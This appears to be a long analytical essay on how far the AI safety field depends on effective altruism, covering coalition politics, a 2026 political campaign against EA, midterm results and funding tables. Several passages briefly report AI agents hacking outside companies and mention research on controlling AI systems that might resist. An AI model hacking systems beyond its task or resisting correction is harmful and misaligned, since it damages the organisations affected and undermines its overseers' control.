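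The label also does harm by making it easier to sort people into camps. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose opinions cut across the camps and who can help each side understand the other. An ethics researcher who worries about extinction could do this, but not if her colleagues assume that everyone with that worry is an effective altruist.

The two camps support many of the same policies, but they have mostly pursued them separately. In September 2023, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than her own side (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over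 Washington*, 2023).

Three years later, these groups had a large audience without EA's help. After the November 2026 midterms, Hendrix (2026) interviewed leaders of Public Citizen, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society for *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, and observed that candidates now had to take a position on AI, data centers and the power of technology companies. Encode is one of the few organizations that have campaigned on both biased algorithms and the dangers of advanced AI.

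### National security officials and congressional staff

Politico's article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits do this. Supporters and critics agreed that Washington had too few technical experts of its own. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By October 2023, the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows had gone to the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

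Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that this network would distract Congress from bias and misinformation. They also thought it would promote licensing of advanced AI, which could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. The evidence that fellows were serving those companies was weak. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it. Politico showed that the fellows had access to people writing AI bills but gave no example of a fellow changing a bill on a funder's behalf.

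Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview.

The complaint about disclosure was stronger. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or AI companies. A neutral name is reasonable for a program that wants fellows with varied opinions, but once a reporter had traced the money, the name made ordinary funding look secret. The Daily Caller News Foundation then retold the story for conservatives, describing Open Philanthropy as "left-wing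 billionaire-backed", whereas the academic critics in Politico had worried about civil rights and corporate power.

Some national security experts accepted that AI was dangerous but resented the idea that they had learned this from EA. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that national security officials had long been dealing with AI when "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. Beall wanted safeguards and called the technology industry's usual approach reckless. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at the RAND Corporation, said there were very real concerns about AI but that neither EA nor its pro-technology rival, effective accelerationism, was "particularly helpful". Safety groups could work with both men on particular problems, probably more easily if they didn't mention EA.

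An EA background didn't always hinder work with conservatives. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, testified to a Senate subpanel about existential risks from AI. Republican senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney may not have known about Alstott's connection to EA.

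The clearest policy that national security hawks and effective altruists share is export controls on advanced chips. The hawks want to stop China from using AI to strengthen its military, and many effective altruists also worry that China has too few limits on AI research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, one Horizon fellow supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department's export bureau. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

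By the time of that 2025 article, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from the program. So two years of publicity about its EA funding hadn't shut Horizon out of Republican Washington, though nobody has counted the offices that turned it down.

### Conservatives and religious groups

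The most ambitious attempt to reach conservatives was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The 30-word statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the inclusion of the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement.

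The other signers included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Evangelical leaders signed, as did Friar Paolo Benanti, whom Gizmodo identifies as the Pope's AI adviser. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* soon afterward put the total at almost 65,000 signatures.

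The preamble gives people different reasons to sign. It lists the loss of jobs, freedom, civil liberties and dignity, along with risks to national security and human extinction, and nobody has to accept the whole list. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who is married to the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley, wrote mainly about chatbots that groom children and make money from advertising. This is the approach Reardon described, in which allies share an aim without sharing a philosophy. It also requires very little of each ally. Bannon and Rice could sign the same 30 words without agreeing on who should enforce the ban or how.

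O'Brien's report never mentions EA. Neutral coverage also reached at least one large conservative audience through Turning Point USA, a youth organization, which ran a news item listing the statement's demands and some of its signers. EA ties came up later, when conservatives began campaigning alongside people from AI safety groups. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner ran the headline "From effective altruists to MAGA" above an article about Humans First, the campaign that two Center for AI Safety employees reportedly incorporated.

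Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign the statement, because he thought they felt unable to stop while their competitors kept going. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. Over the next year, opposition to AI spread on both the left and the right. In September 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described Sanders and Bannon as an example of the strange alliances that the backlash was creating. The statement may have helped, but data centers, job losses and AI systems that hacked companies also gave people reasons to oppose AI.

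### Unions and child-safety groups

Unions and child-safety groups usually want protection from harms their members can already see. But in 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the union supported it even though opponents brought up the center's EA funding. Newsom vetoed the bill.

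Child-safety and AI safety bills did better as separate measures. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and creates a way to report critical incidents. He also signed SB 243, which requires chatbots to have better protections against suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. The Future of Life Institute welcomed both in its newsletter. This loose cooperation doesn't require child-safety and AI safety advocates to adopt each other's priorities.

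EA's neglect of child safety has hurt its relations with child-safety groups more than its reputation has. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat in 2024 that AI companies should test how normal use affects society, particularly children's development. He said he had seen very little of this from EA. A parents' group will care more about a safety organization's record on such problems than about its label.

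The parents might also wonder whether people who mainly fear extinction are using their children to get politicians' attention. They can test this by asking the organization to support a bill that protects children and does nothing about superintelligence. If the organization helps, its motives matter much less.

### The September 2026 campaign

The Trump administration first used EA as an insult during a dispute over military contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic supported all other lawful national security uses, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), but Hegseth wanted no exceptions.

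On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk". In the post, reproduced on the EA Forum page *Department of War*, he referred to the company's "defective altruism" and accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to force the military into submission. Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, and the Council on Foreign Relations called the ban "legally dubious". Forlini quotes Hegseth's line alongside the September attacks, but Hegseth wrote it nearly seven months earlier.

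The accusation didn't deter every potential ally. *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, called the company's two limits "commonsense policies". Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the military. Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already accused the department of bullying, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026). As members of the opposition party, both had reasons to criticize Hegseth whatever they thought of EA.

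In September the administration widened its attack from one company to the whole movement. Curi and Caputo report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

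Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Early that week, the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and said that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". According to Scribner, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, said that EA-linked organizations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would hold America back.

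The following week, a memo about EA began circulating in the White House. Axios obtained a copy and reported that a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House had written it. AFP, in a story eNCA published in November, called it "a White House memo", and Singer called it an internal one. Axios's description is the most reliable because its reporters had the document and addressed who wrote it. An outside adviser's opinion is not an official White House position, even if people there agree with it.

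The adviser claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, and possible machine minds before Americans. The adviser also raised abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds". The memo describes Dario and Daniela Amodei as builders of the EA network, in what the adviser calls "The Anthropic knot". It doesn't directly connect the opinions about abortion or animals to Dario Amodei or to Bankman-Fried, whom it also mentions, but readers who dislike those opinions can make the connection themselves. The memo relied mostly on the EA label's unrelated associations, and it was well suited to turning religious conservatives against people they might otherwise agree with about AI.

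A second document appeared that weekend, just before Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump on 27 September. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a brief of unclear origin that imitated Trump's writing style. The brief's writers accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and of having "deep Democratic ties", and mocked his predictions about job losses with the word "WRONG!" Curi's account of the brief doesn't mention EA, so Amodei's opponents apparently had plenty of other material to use against him.

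Trump and Amodei still met for dinner despite the two documents. Constantin (2026), in *Let's go and let's win*, reports that Trump had used the phrase in the title to sum up his view of AI hours earlier. He clearly hadn't accepted Amodei's warnings.

In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. It also warned that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan reports that a district court had largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment, but that a divided appeals court upheld the "supply-chain risk" designation in September. This is good evidence that political attacks can be expensive, but it doesn't show how much the EA label hurt Anthropic, because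 the dispute was over surveillance and weapons and might have happened without the label.

### Whether keeping a distance helped

Anthropic's leaders had declined the EA label for years, but their opponents applied it to them anyway. Whatever someone calls themselves today, critics can show a tie by pointing to old pledges, investors and marriages. Dropping the name therefore probably won't prevent such attacks, at least if the ties are easy to find.

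Distance may still have reduced the damage. If Dario Amodei had called himself an effective altruist in 2025, the memo could have quoted him instead of relying on his past. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for a slowdown, but none of them became the memo's main villain. Amodei's EA history may explain the difference, but so may his feud with the Pentagon and his politics. A senior official told Axios that White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

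Opponents can also call these groups "doomers" instead of effective altruists, as in Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Researchers can escape the EA label by having no connection to the movement, but they can hardly escape being called doomers if they warn about extinction. Olvera complains that outsiders judge everybody else in AI safety by one wing of the field, which thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, or at least talks that way to spur action.

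The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded Americans that AI is safe. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The poll can't show growth without an earlier one that asked the same question. Americans had also just heard about AI agents breaking into companies and AI executives asking for a slowdown, which could have raised concern while the attacks on EA lowered it. Very few people knew what EA was in 2025, so many respondents may never have connected it with AI risk.

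Older polls suggest support for regulation was already broad. According to Futurism's *Steves Unite*, polling released around the time of the Statement on Superintelligence found that more than 73 percent of Americans wanted robust regulation, and about 64 percent thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. The Future of Life Institute cited another poll in which 70 percent of Republicans considered oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. The institute wants regulation and had a reason to publicize favorable numbers, but researchers can still compare them with later results.

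The midterm elections on 3 November look even better for AI safety at first. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well, that the industry's groups had done poorly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, gives the details:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending by the industry's campaign groups | $27.9 million |
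| Spending by AI safety and "AI populist" groups | $44.4 million |
| Candidates targeted by two populist groups who lost | 11 of 11 |
| Local data center measures that went against the industry | 40 of 41 |
| Voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The most striking record belongs to Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Gage counts both groups as AI populists, a separate faction from AI safety, so their success is weak evidence of how voters treat groups with EA ties. Campaign groups can also choose races they expect to win. If each of the 11 candidates already had a 90 percent chance of losing, all of them would have lost about 31 percent of the time without the groups' involvement. The groups opposing the industry also spent about $1.60 for every dollar spent by the industry's groups.

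Democrats won almost everywhere, which makes it even harder to find the effect of AI, let alone of a label. Hashim thought AI hadn't decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, agreed that AI's influence on Congress was unclear, since more voters mentioned corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than mentioned AI. Both work for the Center for AI Safety, so they would presumably have liked to claim a victory.

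Voters can oppose a data center without caring about superintelligence. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes how Edgewater, Florida, banned data centers in its city charter and Perry, Ohio, limited operators that wanted tax breaks. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. A safety group can work with these voters, but it may lose their support once their electricity bills are no longer a problem.

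In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats shouldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Transformer published her essay next to one titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, so AI safety was still a subject for both parties despite the attacks on EA.

The poll and the election fit two opposite explanations. The EA label may do a lot of damage, and safety campaigns may have succeeded because most of their allies never used it. Or the label may do very little damage, and the allies would have joined anyway. A better test would repeat the 2025 question about oversight and compare Republicans who had seen the September attacks with similar Republicans who hadn't. If support had fallen only among those who saw them, the attacks would be the likely cause. To learn whether the label itself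 changed people's minds, pollsters would still have to ask about the warnings with and without the words "effective altruism".

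## How far the AI safety field still depends on effective altruism

An organization can drop the EA label in an afternoon and still need EA-linked donors to meet its payroll. To judge how much of the AI safety field rests on EA, it is more useful to look at five other things:

- where the field's money comes from
- how its staff first got into the work
- who came up with its ideas and research agendas
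- who sits on boards and decides on grants
- how much of the work would continue if EA-linked funders left

Zachary Robinson has said that global health gets much more EA money than AI does. That doesn't show how much AI safety depends on EA, because it could be true even if EA donors paid every AI safety researcher in the world.

### Money from donors

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has the most complete recent figures. It draws on grant databases, job advertisements and private messages, and gives a best guess where a funder publishes nothing.

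| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
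| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026. It expects to more than double its giving, but the other funders together expect to increase theirs more than fivefold.

These percentages are approximate. Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, so the $160 million it promised in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, counts in full this year even if Resolution takes several years to spend it. The $409 million for 2025 includes a fund that also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million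 in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November, and without its expected $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 percent.

Some money appears in the table twice because a few funders give to other funders. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's budget, also gives through other channels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz is funding about $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round of 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, which is about a fifth of what it gave to all causes that year.

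The EA share of the total depends on which funders count as EA-linked. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) pointed out that being an EA funder isn't a yes-or-no matter. If the term covers only funders that describe themselves as EA, the clearest case on the list is the Transformative AI Fund. It belongs to EA Funds and replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

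Coefficient and Longview also count in the broad sense, which includes bodies with a documented EA history. Several others are arguable, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets its money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, and Lightcone Commons, which grew out of the rationalist community.

| What counts as EA-linked | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 0.2% | 0.2% |
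| Broad: also Coefficient Giving and Longview | 83% | 65% |
| Broadest: also Macroscopic, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund | 96% | 77% |

EA-linked funders supply most of the AI safety field's donations, but funders that describe themselves as EA supply less than 1 percent. Giving by these self-described EA funders has also been shrinking. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

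A long list of funders can make the field look more independent than it is, because independence depends on how much each funder gives. Trace, a database launched in August 2026, covers more than 800 funders of AI safety, although Manifund, which runs it, warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a research nonprofit, credits "a diverse group of leading organizations" and names five of them. But Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient's grant records, lists a $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, Coefficient supplied up to 96 percent of the money.

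Some newer money has no obvious connection to EA. The German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Older foundations have been much more cautious. The Packard Foundation's page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for meetings between leading scientists from different countries. The grants total $450,000, an amount Coefficient commits in about four hours at its 2026 rate.

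### How the denominator changes the answer

Donors, governments and AI companies all pay for AI safety, so the share that comes from EA-linked donors depends on which funders are counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that EA-linked donors give $100 million a year, other donors give $50 million, governments spend $100 million and AI companies spend $250 million. The EA-linked share is then 67 percent of philanthropy, 40 percent of funding from outside the companies, and 20 percent of the total.

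The definition of "EA-linked" can change the result just as much. Suppose only $10 million of the EA-linked donations come from funders that call themselves EA, and $100 million of the company spending comes from a firm whose founders have a documented EA history, as Anthropic's do.

| What counts as EA-linked (invented numbers) | Amount | Share of philanthropy | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
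| Narrow sense | $10 million | 7% | 2% |
| Broad sense, donors only | $100 million | 67% | 20% |
| Broad sense, donors and companies | $200 million | 67% | 40% |

A critic could therefore calculate 67 percent and a defender 2 percent from the same accounts, without either making an arithmetical mistake. The right denominator depends on the question. Total philanthropy is relevant to whether a nonprofit could find another donor, but the total should also include governments and companies when the question is whether EA controls safety work in general.

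Funding from governments and companies is much harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies contributed to it, so it isn't purely public money. Two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI. In October 2026 NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power over five years. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, valued this at $250 million, or $50 million a year, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

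Governments also have powers that donors cannot buy. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, expected that on 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office would become the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI. A regulator with a small budget may influence companies' behavior more than a large research grant does.

Company spending on safety is the most uncertain part. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted the companies' publications but acknowledged that it is doubtful how well this count reflects what people really want to know. A company can publish ten safety papers while spending nearly all its computing budget on a more capable model, or it can do valuable safety work and keep it secret. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staff numbers instead and concluded that everyone focused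 on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Company spending on safety is hard to compare with what the donors give, partly because the companies' safety work overlaps with ordinary product work. Training a chatbot to refuse to help build a weapon, for example, protects both the public and sales. Company spending could easily exceed all the donors' giving if such work counts, but it could be a small fraction of that giving if only research on controlling much more powerful future systems counts.

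### Where the people come from

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same writer's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The writer listed organizations, checked their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what they called an intuitive guess for each.

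The total is probably too low. One reader noticed that the writer kept raising the numbers for past years, apparently because some people appeared in the data only years after they had started. The reader suggested that if this pattern continues, the real number of technical researchers could be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200. A commenter also thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the estimated 30.

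Of the 1,100 people on the list, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta employ about 110, and British, European and American government bodies employ about 135. So at least a fifth of the field works for employers that don't need an EA donor to pay salaries. University groups employ about 130 of the technical researchers, though some of them have had grants from EA-linked funders. The person who made the 2022 estimate later commented on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that they suspected academic work had grown faster than new EA organizations.

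An employer can be independent of EA and still have staff who came from it. Joe Carlsmith, for example, now works at Anthropic but spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy first. Conversely, a physicist who has never heard of EA can take a job at a nonprofit that depends on Coefficient's grants.

Existing surveys don't establish what share of the AI safety field came through effective altruism. In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers and a larger group of effective altruists, but the respondents were volunteers, and some people belong to both groups. One commenter estimated that three-quarters of newcomers in Australia and New Zealand came by other routes, but this was an impression of a small community.

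By one unpublished count, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the field in 2025. Some of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Many fellows won't get permanent jobs, but if even a third do, people who entered in 2026 could soon outnumber those who were in the field when FTX collapsed, and some of the newcomers may know about the collapse only secondhand.

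EA-linked money still pays for many newcomers' entry into AI safety. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 for three years of general support, over a third of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised. In September 2026, Coefficient also gave BlueDot its program of grants for people changing careers, along with money to run it. By November, BlueDot had made 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000 and nearly 1,200 smaller grants averaging about $3,000.

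An engineer could take a BlueDot course, live on a BlueDot grant for six months and join a safety institute without meeting anyone who talks about effective altruism. Even so, EA funding may have made their career possible.

### Where the ideas come from

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety. They describe overlapping groups that merged into one community, and examine how it forms its views through four activities, which are online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities support one another, as when a newcomer reads forecasts on a forum, takes career advice based on them, and then does research that the next forecasters read.

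Ahmed and colleagues show how a small community could create a field with its own standards of evidence. But they studied places that this community had largely built, where EA's influence would be strongest. A similar study of a government testing team or a university computer science department might find much less EA influence.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff give a longer history, in which EA arrived fairly late. The first organizations were Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Their members came from transhumanism, which supports using technology to go beyond human limits, and later from the rationalist community. They thought that aligning a superhuman AI with human values would be extremely difficult and that progress might accelerate suddenly. Researchers still use terms these groups promoted, such as "alignment"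 and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it).

According to Campos and Schiff, influence in the field passed around 2015 to people from the EA movement, particularly Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. They were less pessimistic and expected AI to improve gradually, so they saw more value in experimenting on existing systems and working closely with companies. Amodei and Christiano helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which brought the subject to mainstream researchers. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023.

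This history makes it harder to tell how much the field depends on EA intellectually. Many of the founding ideas came from people who worried about AI before EA had a name, and EA's main contribution may have been to choose which of those ideas to fund. Using a term that an EA-linked researcher popularized isn't a sign of dependence either, just as using methods that alchemists developed doesn't make chemists dependent on alchemy.

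The choice of research agendas is a better test of the field's dependence, and funders probably have more influence over it than in most fields. Campos and Schiff explain that an environmental donor can check water quality or count birds, but nobody can count the extinctions a grant has prevented. AI safety funders therefore have to judge projects by their own theories about how a catastrophe might happen. If one funder supplies most of the money, its theory will affect what researchers study, even if the funder never tells anyone what to conclude.

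Critics have called the result a "near-monoculture", which describes the choice of dangers better than it describes views on strategy. The largest funders have mostly worried about people losing control of advanced AI, so a researcher who thinks the main danger is a small group using AI to seize power has had fewer places to apply. On strategy, Campos and Schiff describe at length the quarrels over whether to pause AI or work for the companies building it.

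### Who decides

Board seats are the easiest measure to understand, but totaling them is among the hardest tasks because it requires looking up the directors of well over a hundred organizations and agreeing on which directors' pasts count as EA ties. At Anthropic, only one of the trustees still has clear EA ties, though the founders keep considerable formal power. Government institutes answer to ministers and legislatures. At nonprofits, a donor whose grant pays for most of the staff doesn't need a board seat to have influence.

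Grant decisions are more concentrated than the number of funders suggests. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 of the roughly 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety at the 13 funders it lists. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for his institute, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

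That speed helps researchers who would otherwise wait months, but it also means that two people's judgment can decide whether an organization exists. This matters even if neither is a committed effective altruist, though Coefficient still chooses causes by EA's criteria.

People with EA backgrounds also advise or work for other funders. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, is one of five advisers to the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The OpenAI Foundation hired a former Coefficient grantmaker, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its life sciences work. Money from non-EA donors is therefore not always allocated independently of people with EA backgrounds. Neither example shows EA control, however, since foundations have few other places to find experienced grantmakers.

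### If EA-linked funders left

Measuring how much a field depends on a funder requires comparing what happens now with what would happen without that funder. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher whose idea ten other teams are also pursuing. A grant to her may add very little, because someone else would have found the result. Similarly, if other donors would replace Coefficient, the field depends on it less than its 54 percent share implies.

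According to Manifund's figures, donors other than Coefficient expect to give about $850 million in 2026, about 50% more than all the listed donors, including Coefficient, gave in 2025. Without the OpenAI Foundation's unconfirmed $250 million, Moskovitz's gifts through other funds and BlueDot's grants, about $560 million would remain, almost exactly the 2025 total. Losing Coefficient would be serious, but the field would survive, with its funding set back by about a year.

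Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety groups got about 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures, through what was then Open Philanthropy. A group that lost such a grant would have to dismiss most of its staff unless another donor quickly replaced the money, even if other groups were well funded.

Coefficient's recent large grants have probably increased this risk. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might resist, was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient in early September 2026, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Coefficient announced more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is getting $68 million over three years and roughly tripling its capacity. Both organizations will be able to do more, but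 they will also have more salaries to cover if the grants end.

One of two partial tests of what happens when a funder leaves came in 2022, when FTX failed and the Future Fund disappeared along with grants that people had been counting on. One EA Forum reader recalled that many people had left their jobs to start safety organizations and then had to compete for funding that had fallen back to its old, lower level. The field still grew from about 400 people to 1,100 over the next three years. But Open Philanthropy remained, so this shows only that AI safety could survive the loss of one EA-linked funder.

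The other, smaller test came when Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might have feelings, and groups close to the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost this funding but found other support. In 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The donors include Moskovitz, whose own foundation had stopped supporting Lightcone.

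Lightcone had advantages that most groups lack, including a well-known website and a long relationship with Tallinn. A think tank with neither might have closed without anyone outside noticing. Organizations that close are the least likely to write publicly about it, which makes the field look more resilient than it is.

### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic could reverse the trend toward a smaller EA-linked share. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the November 2026 IPO price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The same pledges were worth about $38 billion at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion.

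Anthropic's 5,300 employees could add a great deal. When they donate shares, the company matches the gift with Class N common stock. These gifts are separate from the Public Benefit Fund the company has promised. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

A small fraction of these sums could transform AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. A twentieth of that would equal everything donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

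The gifts could make the field more or less dependent on EA, according to whether the founders count as EA-linked. If they spread their $112 billion over 20 years and gave a tenth to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year. Adding that to the donations expected in 2026 would raise the EA-linked share from 65 to 73 percent if all seven founders count as EA-linked, and lower it to 50 percent if none do.

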